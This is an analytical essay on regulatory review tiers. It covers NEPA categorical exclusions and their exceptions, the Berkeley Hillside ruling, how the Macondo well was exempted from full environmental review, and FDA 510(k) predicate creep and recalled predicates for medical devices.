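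The guidance requires less of an agency that adopts another agency's exclusion word for word than of one that cites it as evidence for a new exclusion. An agency citing the exclusion must explain the similarity in a written record and consider whether the new setting calls for further limits. An agency adopting it must consult the originating agency and document the adoption, but does not have to produce such a record.

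According to WilmerHale, the Agriculture Department's new rules let any of its agencies use an exclusion from outside the department once one of them has adopted it. An agency may therefore apply an exclusion without having had any contact with the agency that studied the action.

A borrower also does not automatically lose an exclusion when the originator drops or narrows it. Scarlett says the borrower may keep using the version it adopted "as long as the rationale supporting the categorical exclusion remains valid". This is sensible if the originator just stopped doing that kind of work, but risky if the originator found damage, because the borrower then has to notice the change, find out the reason and decide that its own exclusion is no longer sound. The removal notice may give only a brief reason, and the guidance includes no instruction for the originator to contact borrowers.

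Officials who reuse an old review can face an objection similar to one raised against exclusions, that the original judgement was about a different action. In Nevada, officials approved the first data centre on federal land by relying on an agency's full review of one site for a solar power plant. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that an Interior appeals board put the approval on hold because environmental groups were likely to show that this violated NEPA.

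### Exclusions that Congress makes

Congress can order an agency to create an exclusion or enact one itself. The Congressional Research Service compares the two methods, which differ greatly.

| Origin | Must anyone find that effects are normally insignificant? | Check for extraordinary circumstances in each case | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency creates it | Yes, with a written record | Yes | The agency |
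| Congress orders an agency to create it | Yes, the agency must | Usually | The agency, within the statute |
| Congress enacts it | No | Depends on the statute | Generally only Congress |

Ordering an agency to create exclusions keeps the evidence requirement but takes roughly two years on average. A 2015 statute required the Transportation Department to propose exclusions for railroad projects within a year. The Federal Railroad Administration finished two of them in October 2018, one for test drilling and similar investigations and one for refinancing work that was already complete. Some orders produce no exclusion. After a 1995 statute called for exclusions for certain transportation improvements, agencies proposed some in 2000 but withdrew them in 2002 because commenters disagreed so widely.

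An exclusion written into a statute takes effect at once. In December 2014 Congress excluded certain renewals of grazing permits on public land. The Bureau of Land Management could use the exclusion immediately, without showing that grazing under those permits was normally harmless, though it did not add the exclusion to its written procedures until 2020.

Some statutory exclusions also lack a check for exceptions. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created several for oil and gas work, and the Department of the Interior does not look for extraordinary circumstances when it applies them. One commenter objected that the statute does not strictly require Interior to skip this check. Interior replied that it was continuing its practice of nearly two decades, which does not explain why the practice is justified.

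Congress sometimes has good reasons to act directly. It may want roads rebuilt quickly after a flood even if the rebuilding does some harm, and weighing speed against harm is a legislature's job. It can also write careful limits, as it did in 2012 when it ordered an exclusion for emergency road repairs. The exclusion applied only if the new road had the same location, capacity and design as the old one and work began within two years. Congress also asked for periodic studies of alternatives to roads that repeatedly need rebuilding.

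Statutory exclusions are harder to correct when conditions change. An agency can narrow its own exclusion if it learns that the exclusion is allowing damage, but it must generally apply a statutory one as written until Congress acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could include expiry dates and periodic reviews in the statute.

### What the courts will examine

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court announced a "course correction" in how judges handle NEPA cases. The ruling, Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, concerned the impact statement for a railway in Utah. The Court told lower courts to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions. It said they should generally accept an agency's decisions about how far to pursue indirect effects and whether to study other projects separate in time or place.

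Seven County should make it harder to overturn an exclusion by arguing that the agency weighed its evidence badly. A judge who defers on a thousand-page impact statement will probably also defer on a reasonable record for a cable exclusion. But the agency has to give some reasoning for the judge to defer to. McShane struck down the logging exclusion almost eight months after Seven County because the record contained no consideration of thinning. If other courts rule the same way, agencies will have a strong reason to write a decent record and fairly wide freedom over what to conclude from it.

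District judges have also applied the new deference to the middle tier. Environmental Law Reporter's *Chattooga Conservancy v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2026) summarises a March 2026 ruling in which a judge cited that deference in rejecting a challenge to timber projects. The groups that brought the challenge had argued that the assessments did not properly weigh cumulative carbon emissions.

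Opponents of an exclusion may also have to wait until the agency applies it to a specific project. In December 2025 a federal judge in Virginia dismissed a challenge to newer Forest Service exclusions because the agency had not yet done so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Forest Service Rule Scaling Back Logging Reviews Upheld in Court* (2025). Waiting does not necessarily prevent a later challenge. The Oregon groups could challenge a rule from 1992 because a 2024 Supreme Court decision opened much older rules to new challenges, as Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Court Applies SCOTUS Holding in Corner Post* explains. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Oregon Wild v. United States Forest Service* (2026) adds that the groups needed an injury within six years of filing suit, regardless of the exclusion's age.

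Few exclusions are challenged in court. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 substantive NEPA cases for 2025, of which two involved a categorical exclusion and 27 involved an assessment or impact statement, though exclusions make up around nine in ten NEPA decisions. Most exclusions are probably too trivial to fight over, but agencies also don't have to announce each use of a borrowed exclusion, so people who might sue may never hear about the approval.

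Two environmental groups, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club, sued Interior on December 18, 2025 over the interim version of its new NEPA rules. Their main complaint, according to Hefter's *Center For Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026), is that Interior abolished mandatory public participation in environmental reviews without first asking for comment. The court had not ruled on the merits by mid-March 2026. A related suit against the Agriculture Department followed on January 28, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2026).

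Both suits predate CEQ's April guidance, which would be hard to challenge anyway because it is not binding. A project that depends on a new exclusion is more vulnerable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, may still require public comment on new exclusions even though CEQ no longer does. If a court agreed, an applicant could lose an approval because the agency had skipped public comment on the exclusion before the applicant applied.

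## Exceptions that return an exempt action to review, and the Macondo well

Even when a proposal fits an exempt category, the official must check for extraordinary circumstances, which are features that make it more dangerous than others in the category. Laying a mile of cable in ground that roadworks have already dug up may fit an exclusion, but if the trench would cut through an old burial ground, the agency may have to write an environmental assessment.

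*The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander 2011), a Congressional Research Service report, reprints the 12 circumstances that the Department of the Interior checked for at the time. Some are largely matters of fact, such as whether an action would break an environmental law, but others depend on opinion, such as whether it involves "unique or unknown environmental risks".

### Bars and prompts

An exception can bar the exemption and require review once someone finds the listed feature, or it can merely prompt an official to consider the feature before deciding whether to apply the exemption.

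Under the Interior Department's older list of exceptions, staff had to prepare an environmental document for any action that might have adverse effects on an endangered species, among other things. The version in force by 2009 referred instead to "significant impacts" on the species, so staff had to judge how serious the harm would be before the exception applied.

In CEQ's 2026 guidance, Scarlett prefers to treat an extraordinary circumstance as a prompt for a closer look. It rules out a categorical exclusion only if the agency's own procedures make it disqualifying. Otherwise, the agency may still use the exclusion if it finds that significant harm is unlikely or modifies the action to avoid the harm. It should briefly record its reasons.

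Suppose 100 out of 1,000 road repairs are near the habitat of an endangered species, and five of those 100 would do serious harm. A rule that bars exemptions near habitat would send all 100 to review, 95 of them needlessly. Officials who judged each case correctly nine times out of ten would send only about 14 to review and miss about one harmful repair for every 2,000 road repairs. Case-by-case judgment seems preferable at that accuracy, but if officials recognised only half of the harmful repairs, they would miss five for every 2,000 road repairs. Such misses, like other false exemptions, are hard to count.

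The main argument for a bar is that it is harder for officials to give in to pressure. The official often works for the agency that wants the project, and an outsider can check whether a site is in a wetland much more easily than whether an official weighed the wetland properly. The main argument against a bar is that it also applies to trivial cases, such as repainting a guardrail beside a marsh. Officials who often see such cases may start to read the exception narrowly, which weakens it for serious cases too. A bar also needs a clear trigger, because if the wording is vague, someone has to judge whether it applies at all.

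The guidance also lets an agency combine exclusions, if its procedures provide for that. Suppose a company wants to bury a cable, build an equipment hut and acquire the land under the hut, and a different exclusion covers each part. The agency can exempt the whole project in a single written determination that also considers extraordinary circumstances. It then doesn't have to assess a project whose parts it normally considers harmless. But the evidence behind each exclusion concerns one kind of action, and may not cover a trench and a hut on the same small site. The official has to find that the whole project is unlikely to do significant harm, possibly with no past study of such a combination.

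Another agency that must approve the same project may then rely on the first agency's determination if its own decision adds no impacts that the first agency left out, so only one official may have checked the site.

### The Berkeley test for unusual circumstances

California's environmental review law exempts several classes of project, including the construction of a single house. A project loses the exemption if there is a reasonable possibility that it will have a significant effect "due to unusual circumstances". In *Berkeley Hillside Preservation v. City of Berkeley* (2015), the Supreme Court of California explained what an objector has to show.

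Mitchell Kapor and Freada Kapor-Klein wanted to replace a house on a steep, wooded lot in Berkeley with a 6,478-square-foot house and a 3,394-square-foot, ten-car garage. The city exempted the project from review both as a single house and as development on a small urban site. Objectors submitted evidence that only 17 of Berkeley's more than 17,000 single-family houses were larger than 6,000 square feet. The site is near the Hayward fault, and an engineer, Lawrence Karp, warned that its steep banks of fill would probably lurch in an earthquake.

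A lower court had ruled for the objectors, reasoning that a possible significant effect is itself an unusual circumstance. The Supreme Court disagreed. A project with no possibility of a significant effect is already outside the law, so on the lower court's reading the exemptions would have no work to do. It set out two steps:

1. Does the project have some feature, such as its size or location, that is unusual for the exempt class? The agency decides this as a question of fact, and a court must accept its answer if any substantial evidence supports it.
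2. If so, is there a reasonable possibility that the unusual feature will cause a significant effect? Here the objector needs only a "fair argument" backed by substantial evidence, even if there is good evidence on the other side.

An objector can also satisfy both steps at once with convincing evidence that the project *will* have a significant effect.

The case went back to the California Court of Appeal, which upheld the exemption at the first step in September 2015 (*Berkeley Hillside Preservation v. City of Berkeley*, 2015). The city had pointed to 16 properties within 300 feet with larger buildings relative to their lots, and the Supreme Court had allowed comparisons with the neighbourhood. Another engineer had studied the site and found no landslide hazard. The court rejected Karp's warning because it relied on a drawing that was not part of the approved plans. The objectors had also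 conceded that the house fitted both exempt classes, which badly weakened their claim that it was unlike others in those classes. The judges accepted that a layperson might well call the house unusually large, but said they could not substitute their own judgement for the city's.

The result depended heavily on what the house was compared with. By the objectors' count, it would be among the largest 0.1% of houses in Berkeley, but relative to its lot it was smaller than several of its neighbours. The test lets the agency choose the comparison, even though the agency has already approved the project.

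Justice Liu agreed with sending the case back but objected to the majority's two-step test. Liu argued that if a class of projects normally does no significant harm, a project in that class that may do such harm is already unusual. Exemptions would still be useful under this reading because they save the agency an initial study and leave the objector to produce the evidence. The majority called that advantage largely illusory. Liu's reading would probably catch more projects that were wrongly exempted, but the majority's makes it harder for a single hostile expert to undo an exemption.

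Both routes in the majority's test are poorly suited to rare disasters. If every project in a class carries the same small chance of catastrophe, none of them is unusual, and nobody can prove in advance that a particular one *will* cause harm.

The objectors also argued that a project that needs a traffic plan during construction cannot be exempt. They cited an earlier case about a house in a protected streamside area in Marin County, in which the California Court of Appeal held that an agency deciding whether a project is exempt may not rely on measures to reduce the project's harm. The court in the Berkeley case did not dispute that rule, but it treated the traffic plan as a routine condition rather than a measure of that kind.

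CEQ's guidance takes nearly the opposite approach to California's, because it lets an agency modify a project and keep the exclusion. This can fix a simple problem quickly. For example, moving a trench away from a tortoise burrow removes the danger, and a full assessment might add little. Modifying the project is riskier when safety depends on something people must do later, such as cleaning up a spill, because nobody has tested whether they can do it.

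### How the Macondo well was exempted

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on an exploratory well called Macondo, in 4,992 feet of water. Eleven crew members died. Alexander gives an estimate of 4.1 million barrels of oil released into the Gulf before crews capped the well in mid-July. BP held the lease. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that then regulated offshore drilling, had approved the well under categorical exclusions.

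The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) gives the fullest account of that approval. It traces the decisions that led to the well but does not assess whether MMS's environmental studies were adequate, because lawsuits were pending.

| Date | Decision | Level of review |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | National leasing programme for 2007–2012 | EIS |
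| April 2007 | Eleven lease sales in the western and central Gulf | EIS |
| October 2007 | Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo site | EA, which found no *new* significant impact |
| March and April 2009 | BP's exploration plan and a revision of it | Categorical exclusion |
| May 2009 to April 2010 | Four permits to drill | Categorical exclusion |

CEQ dates the exclusions to 1981 and 1986, though Alexander traces the one for exploration plans to 1978. Either way, the exclusions came before deepwater drilling was common. Companies drilled 3,754 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water between 1974 and 2010, but only about 330 of them by 1986.

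MMS applied the exclusion for exploration plans to Macondo, even though the exclusion's own terms did not cover facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" or those using "new or unusual technology".

The wording doesn't specify a depth, or how many wells must be drilled before deep water counts as tested. By 2009 an official could reasonably have said that thousands of wells were a sufficient test. But according to MMS figures that Alexander cites, drilling in 3,000 to 5,000 feet of water had begun only in the late 1990s. MMS's 2000 assessment of deepwater drilling also found that no major blowout had yet occurred in the deep Gulf. So companies with plenty of experience drilling there had almost none in stopping a major blowout.

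MMS also checked for extraordinary circumstances. Its staff could attach conditions to an approval to prevent such circumstances, much as CEQ now recommends. Alexander found that the review forms for BP's plan covered archaeological remains and seafloor communities but did not explicitly mention any other exception.

The permits to drill had a separate exclusion, which applied if an approved plan already described the well. One exclusion therefore depended on another, because MMS had approved the plan without an assessment. MMS approved two of the four permits on the day BP submitted them, one on March 15, 2010, and the other on April 15, five days before the explosion. This left practically no time for anyone to raise a new environmental question. It doesn't prove that the engineers were careless, because both permits were for a "by-pass" at a well that MMS had already approved.

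The law gave MMS only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, and Interior later asked Congress for 90. The deadline explains only part of what happened, because MMS wrote assessments for exploration plans in other regions, including the Arctic, under the same law. CEQ also noted that the agency might have some freedom to decide when an application was complete, which started the 30 days.

### The spill that no environmental study considered

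The early studies considered much smaller oil spills. Alexander reports that the impact statement for the national programme assumed a large spill would be 1,500 barrels from a platform or 4,600 from a pipeline. The statement for the Gulf lease sales modelled a spill of 4,600 barrels. Both concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before reaching the shore and have a minimal effect. CEQ says the Gulf statement also drew conclusions about spills of over 10,000 barrels, but Alexander found no analysis of the impacts of such a spill.

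The later reviews relied on these studies. The assessment for Lease Sale 206 incorporated much of the Gulf statement by reference and added no details about spills. When BP submitted its exploration plan, the environmental reviewers looked at how normal operations might affect fixed features such as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They did not analyse spills, because MMS had already done so at the lease sale stage.

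But BP's plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels *per day*. At that rate, the well would release the 4,600 barrels in the Gulf statement in about 41 minutes. The plan also cited a spill response plan that BP said could handle 300,000 barrels a day. Another MMS office compared BP's worst case with the company's clean-up capacity while the environmental reviewers were finishing their work. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, none of this information appears in MMS's environmental documents.

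MMS also had an estimate of how long a blowout might last, because the 2000 assessment had said that controlling one in deep water could take 60 to 120 days. Multiplying BP's worst-case daily flow by 60 days gives almost 10 million barrels, about twice the 4.9 million that leaked, part of which crews captured. The 4,600-barrel figure was too low by a factor of about a thousand. MMS could have made a much better estimate from the two numbers it already had, but they were in separate documents written nine years apart.

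MMS based its spill probabilities on spills in US waters since 1964, which made large spills look less likely. This left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in the Gulf that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months, even though the Gulf statement discussed the damage it caused. Even if Mexican rules and equipment were different, that would justify giving the accident less weight, not excluding it.

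Courts had accepted limited study of spills at the leasing stage because they expected more detailed study later. In a 1984 case about leases off Alaska, objectors wanted the government to study a spill of 100,000 barrels. The appeals court refused to require that study, saying more information would become available as companies surveyed their sites and planned to drill. At Macondo, MMS put off the detailed work at the leasing stage, then treated it as done when BP was about to drill, so the later study never took place.

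### Low risk per well, high risk overall

The Gulf statement called spills of more than 1,000 barrels "low-probability events". A few pages later it gave a 69–86% chance of at least one such spill from the central Gulf leases over 40 years. A separate MMS analysis two months later put the chance at 94–96%.

Both descriptions can be right, because a large spill can be unlikely at any one well but likely to happen somewhere. If each well had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large spill, the chance of at least one among 1,500 wells would be 78%. The real calculation is more complicated, partly because pipelines also leak. An official who looks at one well and calls a large spill unlikely will nearly always be right, even though the agency should expect one eventually.

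Alexander points to another figure in the same statement, a chance of more than 99% of at least one spill of over 10,000 barrels. This figure includes spills from pipelines and shuttle tankers. It must cover more activity than the 69–86% range for spills of over 1,000 barrels, since every spill of over 10,000 barrels is also one of over 1,000. MMS thus considered a spill of over 10,000 barrels nearly certain somewhere, but modelled only a spill less than half that size.

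None of these figures measures the chance of a disaster like Macondo, which MMS did not consider reasonably foreseeable. But one such loss can outweigh all the smaller ones, as in the earlier example of a category with a single large loss. Spreading the 4.1 million barrels over all 3,754 deepwater wells gives an average of about 1,100 barrels per well, which is above MMS's 1,000-barrel threshold for a large spill. That average comes from a single accident, so it is a very uncertain guide to the future.

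One serious study of a catastrophic blowout could serve hundreds of wells, provided that officials used its results when they approved each one. Reviewing each well separately is therefore not the obvious remedy for this kind of risk. The Council on Environmental Quality similarly said that the very low risk from a single well may not justify further analysis, but that decision-makers could still benefit from information on the effects of a spill.

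### Whether another review would have helped

MMS had a reasonable defence. It had already produced two impact statements and an assessment, and repeating their contents for every well would have wasted time. CEQ also found that relying on broad studies when approving particular sites was generally in line with NEPA practice.

Alexander answers that this justifies a shorter study that builds on the earlier ones, not an exclusion. An action's effects can be significant even if they have already been studied. When Alexander wrote, no court had ruled on whether MMS's exclusion was lawful.

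The more practical problem is that the earlier studies had not considered a spill nearly as large as the one in BP's plan. But another assessment might not have considered one either, since the assessment for Lease Sale 206 repeated the earlier conclusions, and a reviewer with 30 days to study BP's plan might have done the same.

A good assessment might not have prevented the blowout either. Environmental reviewers mainly study what an accident would do to the sea and the coast, while engineers decide whether a well is safe to drill. Reviewers who took the 162,000 barrels seriously could more plausibly have improved preparations for a spill, for example by asking how BP would collect 300,000 barrels a day or whether a suitable rig was available to drill a relief well. MMS's 2000 assessment had raised the problem of finding such a rig and proposed evaluating measures to prevent and contain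 spills. CEQ found that none of the later environmental documents for Macondo included those measures.

An assessment would also have given outsiders something to challenge. MMS wrote one for an exploration plan in the Beaufort Sea, off Alaska, after much the same series of earlier studies. A federal appeals court found the assessment inadequate in 2008, and MMS later withdrew its approval of the plan, which made the case moot.

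Macondo may therefore have been a false exemption, but the evidence does not establish it. The most likely benefit of more review was a smaller spill, though nobody can say how much smaller. The evidence is much clearer that MMS kept using a category from the early days of deepwater drilling after such drilling had changed, and that the exception for untested conditions was too vague to prevent this.

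### The rules since 2010

On the day CEQ published its findings, the Department of the Interior restricted offshore exclusions to activities with limited environmental risk (*Categorical Exclusions for Gulf Offshore Activity to be Limited*, 2010). It told staff not to use them for deepwater drilling like the Deepwater Horizon's, even after a temporary ban on such drilling ended. According to Alexander, the written directive barred the exploration-plan exclusion for any project with a subsea blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed that can seal a well. This is a much better trigger than "relatively untested deepwater" because an official can tell whether it applies by reading the equipment list.

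A 2008 notice had excused many Gulf operators, including BP at Macondo, from describing a possible blowout. In June 2010 Interior also withdrew that exemption and required companies to provide blowout and worst-case scenarios, including for plans they had already submitted.

Interior also broke up MMS. Its offshore work eventually went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handles leasing and plans, and a separate safety bureau. In April 2026 the department began a phased plan to reunite them as the Marine Minerals Administration.

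Rewriting the exclusions was slower. In October 2010 the Interior Department opened a formal review of them, which drew 21 letters and 3,264 copies of a form letter. In its later account of the review, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management reports no outcome and says the exclusions from the 1980s still exist.

In 2026, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management writes environmental assessments for individual exploration plans. Its *Finding of No Significant Impact* for Exploration Plan N-10269, for example, cites Interior's NEPA rules, Interior's handbook and the bureau's own policy as the reasons for the evaluation. Since CEQ's guidance defers to an agency's own procedures, a plan like BP's would probably get an assessment today, but Interior could relax its rules and policy without a new law.

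CEQ's CE Explorer database still lists some offshore exclusions. One covers minor revisions to approved exploration plans. Another covers exploration drilling within a project that has already been through NEPA review, though it is listed under the bureau's internal programmes, not its permits for companies.

E&E News' *Interior skips NEPA analysis for offshore drilling expansion* reports that Interior will not carry out a NEPA analysis, the first study in the series, for its next five-year leasing programme. The programme proposes 34 lease sales from 2026 to 2031, some in new areas off California and in the High Arctic. BOEM called the analysis discretionary and cited two appeals court rulings. Every earlier programme since 1980 had referred to such an analysis. A 2025 regional impact statement still covers lease sales and later activities in the Gulf, but the first environmental study for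 the new areas will have to come at a later stage.

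## Medical device classes and approval by resemblance

The Macondo well was exempt because it fit an old category, although drilling had changed since the agency wrote that category. Medical devices can also end up in a tier that no longer suits them, because almost every new device that the FDA reviews gets to market by resembling an older one. An official examines each new device, but mostly to see how it differs from the older one.

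### From exemption to full review

A company with a new device first looks for its type in the FDA's regulations. If the type is exempt, as tongue depressors and most other class I devices are, the company can start selling without a review. In their systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012) put the exempt share of newly marketed devices at about two-thirds.

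If the device type is not exempt, the company looks for a predicate, which must not need premarket approval, according to an FDA notice in the Federal Register (2025). The company has to show that its device has a similar use and similar technology, and that it is as safe and effective as the predicate despite any technical differences. For a powered wheelchair or a nail for a broken shin, this usually takes laboratory tests and a written comparison, not a trial in patients.

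Few devices go through PMA. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted an average of 2,825 clearances a year through 510(k) from 2008 to 2017, against 31 original approvals a year through PMA, in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*. PMA is also much slower. Kramer and colleagues reviewed one study that put the average at 27 months after 2007, compared with 4.5 months for a 510(k), though they thought its methods were unclear and probably biased towards the industry's view.

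A device with no predicate starts in class III, even if it is harmless, because of how the law defines the classes. A type belongs in class II if regulators know enough to write special controls for it, such as performance standards or a patient registry. It belongs in class III if they know too little to be confident in such controls and the device either sustains life, matters greatly for preventing impairment of health, or might pose an unreasonable risk. Class III therefore depends on missing information as well as on danger, and regulators lack information about a new type. The default applies the same caution to every new type and leaves the company, which is best placed to supply the evidence, to argue for a lower class.

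NEPA is less strict with uncertain cases, since a project whose effects may or may not be significant can start with an environmental assessment. The device rule errs towards needless review, and the De Novo route exists to limit this. A company whose new device has low or moderate risk can ask the FDA to place that type of device in a lower class. In 2018, the FDA used this route to classify one kind of software for detecting and diagnosing disease in medical images. As PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains, a device classified through De Novo can then serve as a predicate, so later companies can use 510(k).

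The default also gives companies a strong reason to find a predicate, even a distant one, because a variation on an older device can reach patients years earlier than a device treated as new.

### How small steps add up

If device B is much like A, and C is much like B, C may still be rather unlike A. Researchers call this accumulated change "predicate creep". Suppose that each new device keeps 90% of the features that matter in its predicate. After seven generations, only about 48% of the original features would remain, even though no reviewer saw a change of more than 10%.

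Surgeons implant surgical mesh to repair soft tissue. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) took all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and traced their predicates, the earlier devices they were cleared for resembling, then those devices' predicates, and so on. They found a predicate in public records for 74 of the meshes. The typical mesh cited just one predicate, and the cited devices were on average about 4.5 years older. But the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165.

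Fifty-two of the 74 could be traced to a mesh sold before 1976, when the law did not require makers to prove that devices were safe or effective. The others traced back to devices whose records named no predicate. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, and Zargar and Carr found no clinical data for any of the eleven in the FDA's public files, though the FDA may have seen clinical data that it did not publish.

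Three meshes in the network were later recalled because flaws in their design or material had caused serious harm. By then they had been on sale for up to five years, long enough to become predicates, and 12 of the 74 recent meshes descend from at least one of them. Those 12 don't necessarily have the same flaws. The records list the devices each company claimed its mesh resembled, but not the features the mesh inherited, and a company may well have changed the part that failed.

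Creep can also happen when a device combines the functions of familiar devices into something unfamiliar. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) traced the da Vinci Si, a surgeon-controlled system of robotic arms that the FDA cleared in February 2009. They found 50 devices in its network, under 15 product codes. The FDA uses these codes to group devices with the same use and technology, so a change of code between a predicate and its successor suggests a change in the kind of device. The da Vinci's ancestors include laparoscopes, cryosurgical units for freezing tissue and a surgical sponge.

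Lefkovich and Rothenberg also warn that a company could get a "step" device cleared mainly to use it as a predicate for something more ambitious. They say the da Vinci had been on the market for over 15 years without a major recall, though their table lists 24 moderate recalls for the Si model alone, and they do not claim that creep made it dangerous. The route is meant to allow some creep, since clearing only identical devices would prevent improvements.

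They propose letting a jump between product codes trigger a demand for more evidence, such as a small clinical trial. This would work like a well-drafted exception to a categorical exclusion, because the FDA already assigns the codes and anyone can look them up. But some codes may change for administrative reasons, which they did not investigate.

Combination did go wrong with the metal-on-metal hip, an implant whose ball and socket are both metal. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one of these implants, the DePuy ASR XL, to 95 different devices. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, the ASR XL had a new combination of three characteristics, and the company justified each by pointing to a different predicate. Nobody had to test the combination in patients before it went on sale.

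The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008. DePuy's ASR hips were recalled in 2010, after national joint registries in Australia and in England and Wales reported unexpectedly high rates of early repeat surgery, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*. A clinical trial that follows enough patients for long enough has a fair chance of catching common, early failures, so this hip is better evidence for fuller review than a device with a rare or slow fault would be. The FDA has since stopped accepting "split predicates", where a company cites one device for the intended use and another for the technology, but companies may still cite several predicates.

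Even without predicate creep, a finding of substantial equivalence means only that the new device is "no less safe and no less effective" than its predicate, as Ardaugh and colleagues put it. If nobody ever tested the predicate, the finding provides little evidence of how safe either device is.

### Devices built on recalled ones

A recall does not always take a device off the market, because correcting a label or a part also counts. The FDA's most serious category is a Class I recall, where serious injury or death is reasonably likely. The term is confusing because class I *devices* are the least risky.

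Harlan Krumholz, a Yale researcher, told the Yale Daily News (2023) that a recalled device can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA itself pulled it from the market. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, so this exception seldom applies.

Krumholz co-wrote the main study of the consequences, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023), in the medical journal JAMA. The researchers started with all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. They could identify predicates for 127, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. They also examined later devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

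The 44% figure applies to devices that had already failed badly, not to all new devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite one estimate that about 4.3% of all new devices have a recalled predicate.

A ban on recalled predicates would come too late in most cases. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the next device was cleared. In the other cases, the fault was not yet public when the FDA made its decision. Catching those would require someone to check every device descended from the faulty one after a serious recall. Zargar and Carr wanted the FDA to publish full family trees, which would make such checks much easier.

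The sixfold difference may also overstate the effect of inheritance. Some kinds of device fail more often than others, and a recalled predicate is partly a sign that the new device belongs to a kind that fails often. Matching should remove some of this bias, but probably not all.

A companion study reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023) reports that the researchers used software to extract records on 35,176 devices, of which 4,007 had been recalled. MedTech Dive reported that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, while devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. Predicates too new for their faults to have emerged may therefore pose more risk than old ones.

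The FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 of these recalls over five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway. This comparison understates the recall rate because, at recent rates of about 2,800 clearances a year, 120,000 devices would represent some four decades of clearances, not five years. Serious recalls are still rare, and most devices with a recalled predicate will never have one, but that is no reason to skip an easy check on the small group with a much higher risk.

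### High-risk types left on the lighter route

The metal-on-metal hip was a class III device and would ordinarily have needed a PMA, but a transitional arrangement from 1976 let it avoid one. Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues (2023), in *Medical device risk (re)classification*, explain that more than 170 high-risk device types, including artificial hips and cardiac defibrillators, were already on sale when Congress gave the FDA authority over devices. To avoid cutting patients off from them, the FDA let these types use the 510(k) route until it could decide on each one.

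Those decisions took until 2019. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing them, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, but in 2009 the agency still had 26 device types left to decide. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared more submissions for high-risk class III devices through the lighter 510(k) route than it approved through original PMA applications. Kramer and colleagues report GAO figures of 228 clearances and about 169 approvals, out of 217 original PMA applications. The FDA also approved most of the 784 requests to change devices that already had a PMA.

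The arrangement lasted partly because makers could keep using the cheaper route until the FDA decided, and the FDA had to do a lot of work to end it. A deadline after which each device type automatically needed a PMA would have closed that route even if the FDA had not acted, but it could also have taken useful devices off the market because officials were slow.

When the FDA decided the last 26, it kept ten in class III, moved ten down to class II and split the other six, putting some versions in each class. The lighter route had arguably been right for the ten it moved down. The ten that stayed are more worrying, because the FDA had cleared new versions for decades without the full review it then concluded they needed. Automated external defibrillators, which restart the heart with a shock, were among these ten. In the three years before that decision, over 40 recalls had affected more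 than two million defibrillators.

One of the split types also shows predicate creep. The FDA had cleared small pumps for supporting a failing heart on the grounds that they were equivalent to older pumps used in heart-lung bypass. It eventually found significant differences between the two and too little evidence that the heart-support pumps were safe and effective, so it put those pumps in class III.

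Mooghali and colleagues doubt some of the other decisions. The FDA moved at least some versions of the intra-aortic balloon pump, another heart device, to a lower class. The pump had 18 Class I recalls before its reclassification and 69 after it, though these counts are not adjusted for how many pumps were in use or how closely hospitals reported problems. It is more telling that the researchers found no reclassification based on a new clinical study, even though many of these devices had been in wide use for decades.

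### What recall counts can show

Critics of the 510(k) route have often relied on a 2011 study by Zuckerman and colleagues, which examined 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. According to Kramer and colleagues, 71% of these recalls involved devices cleared through 510(k) and 7% involved exempt devices. Thirteen of the 80 recalls of 510(k) devices involved class III types.

A route's share of recalls is hard to interpret without the number of devices that took that route. Dubin and colleagues supplied that number in a study of every device that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or originally approved through PMA from 2008 to 2017. They followed the devices until the end of 2019.

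| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Share of all 5,362 recall events | 97.3% | 2.7% |
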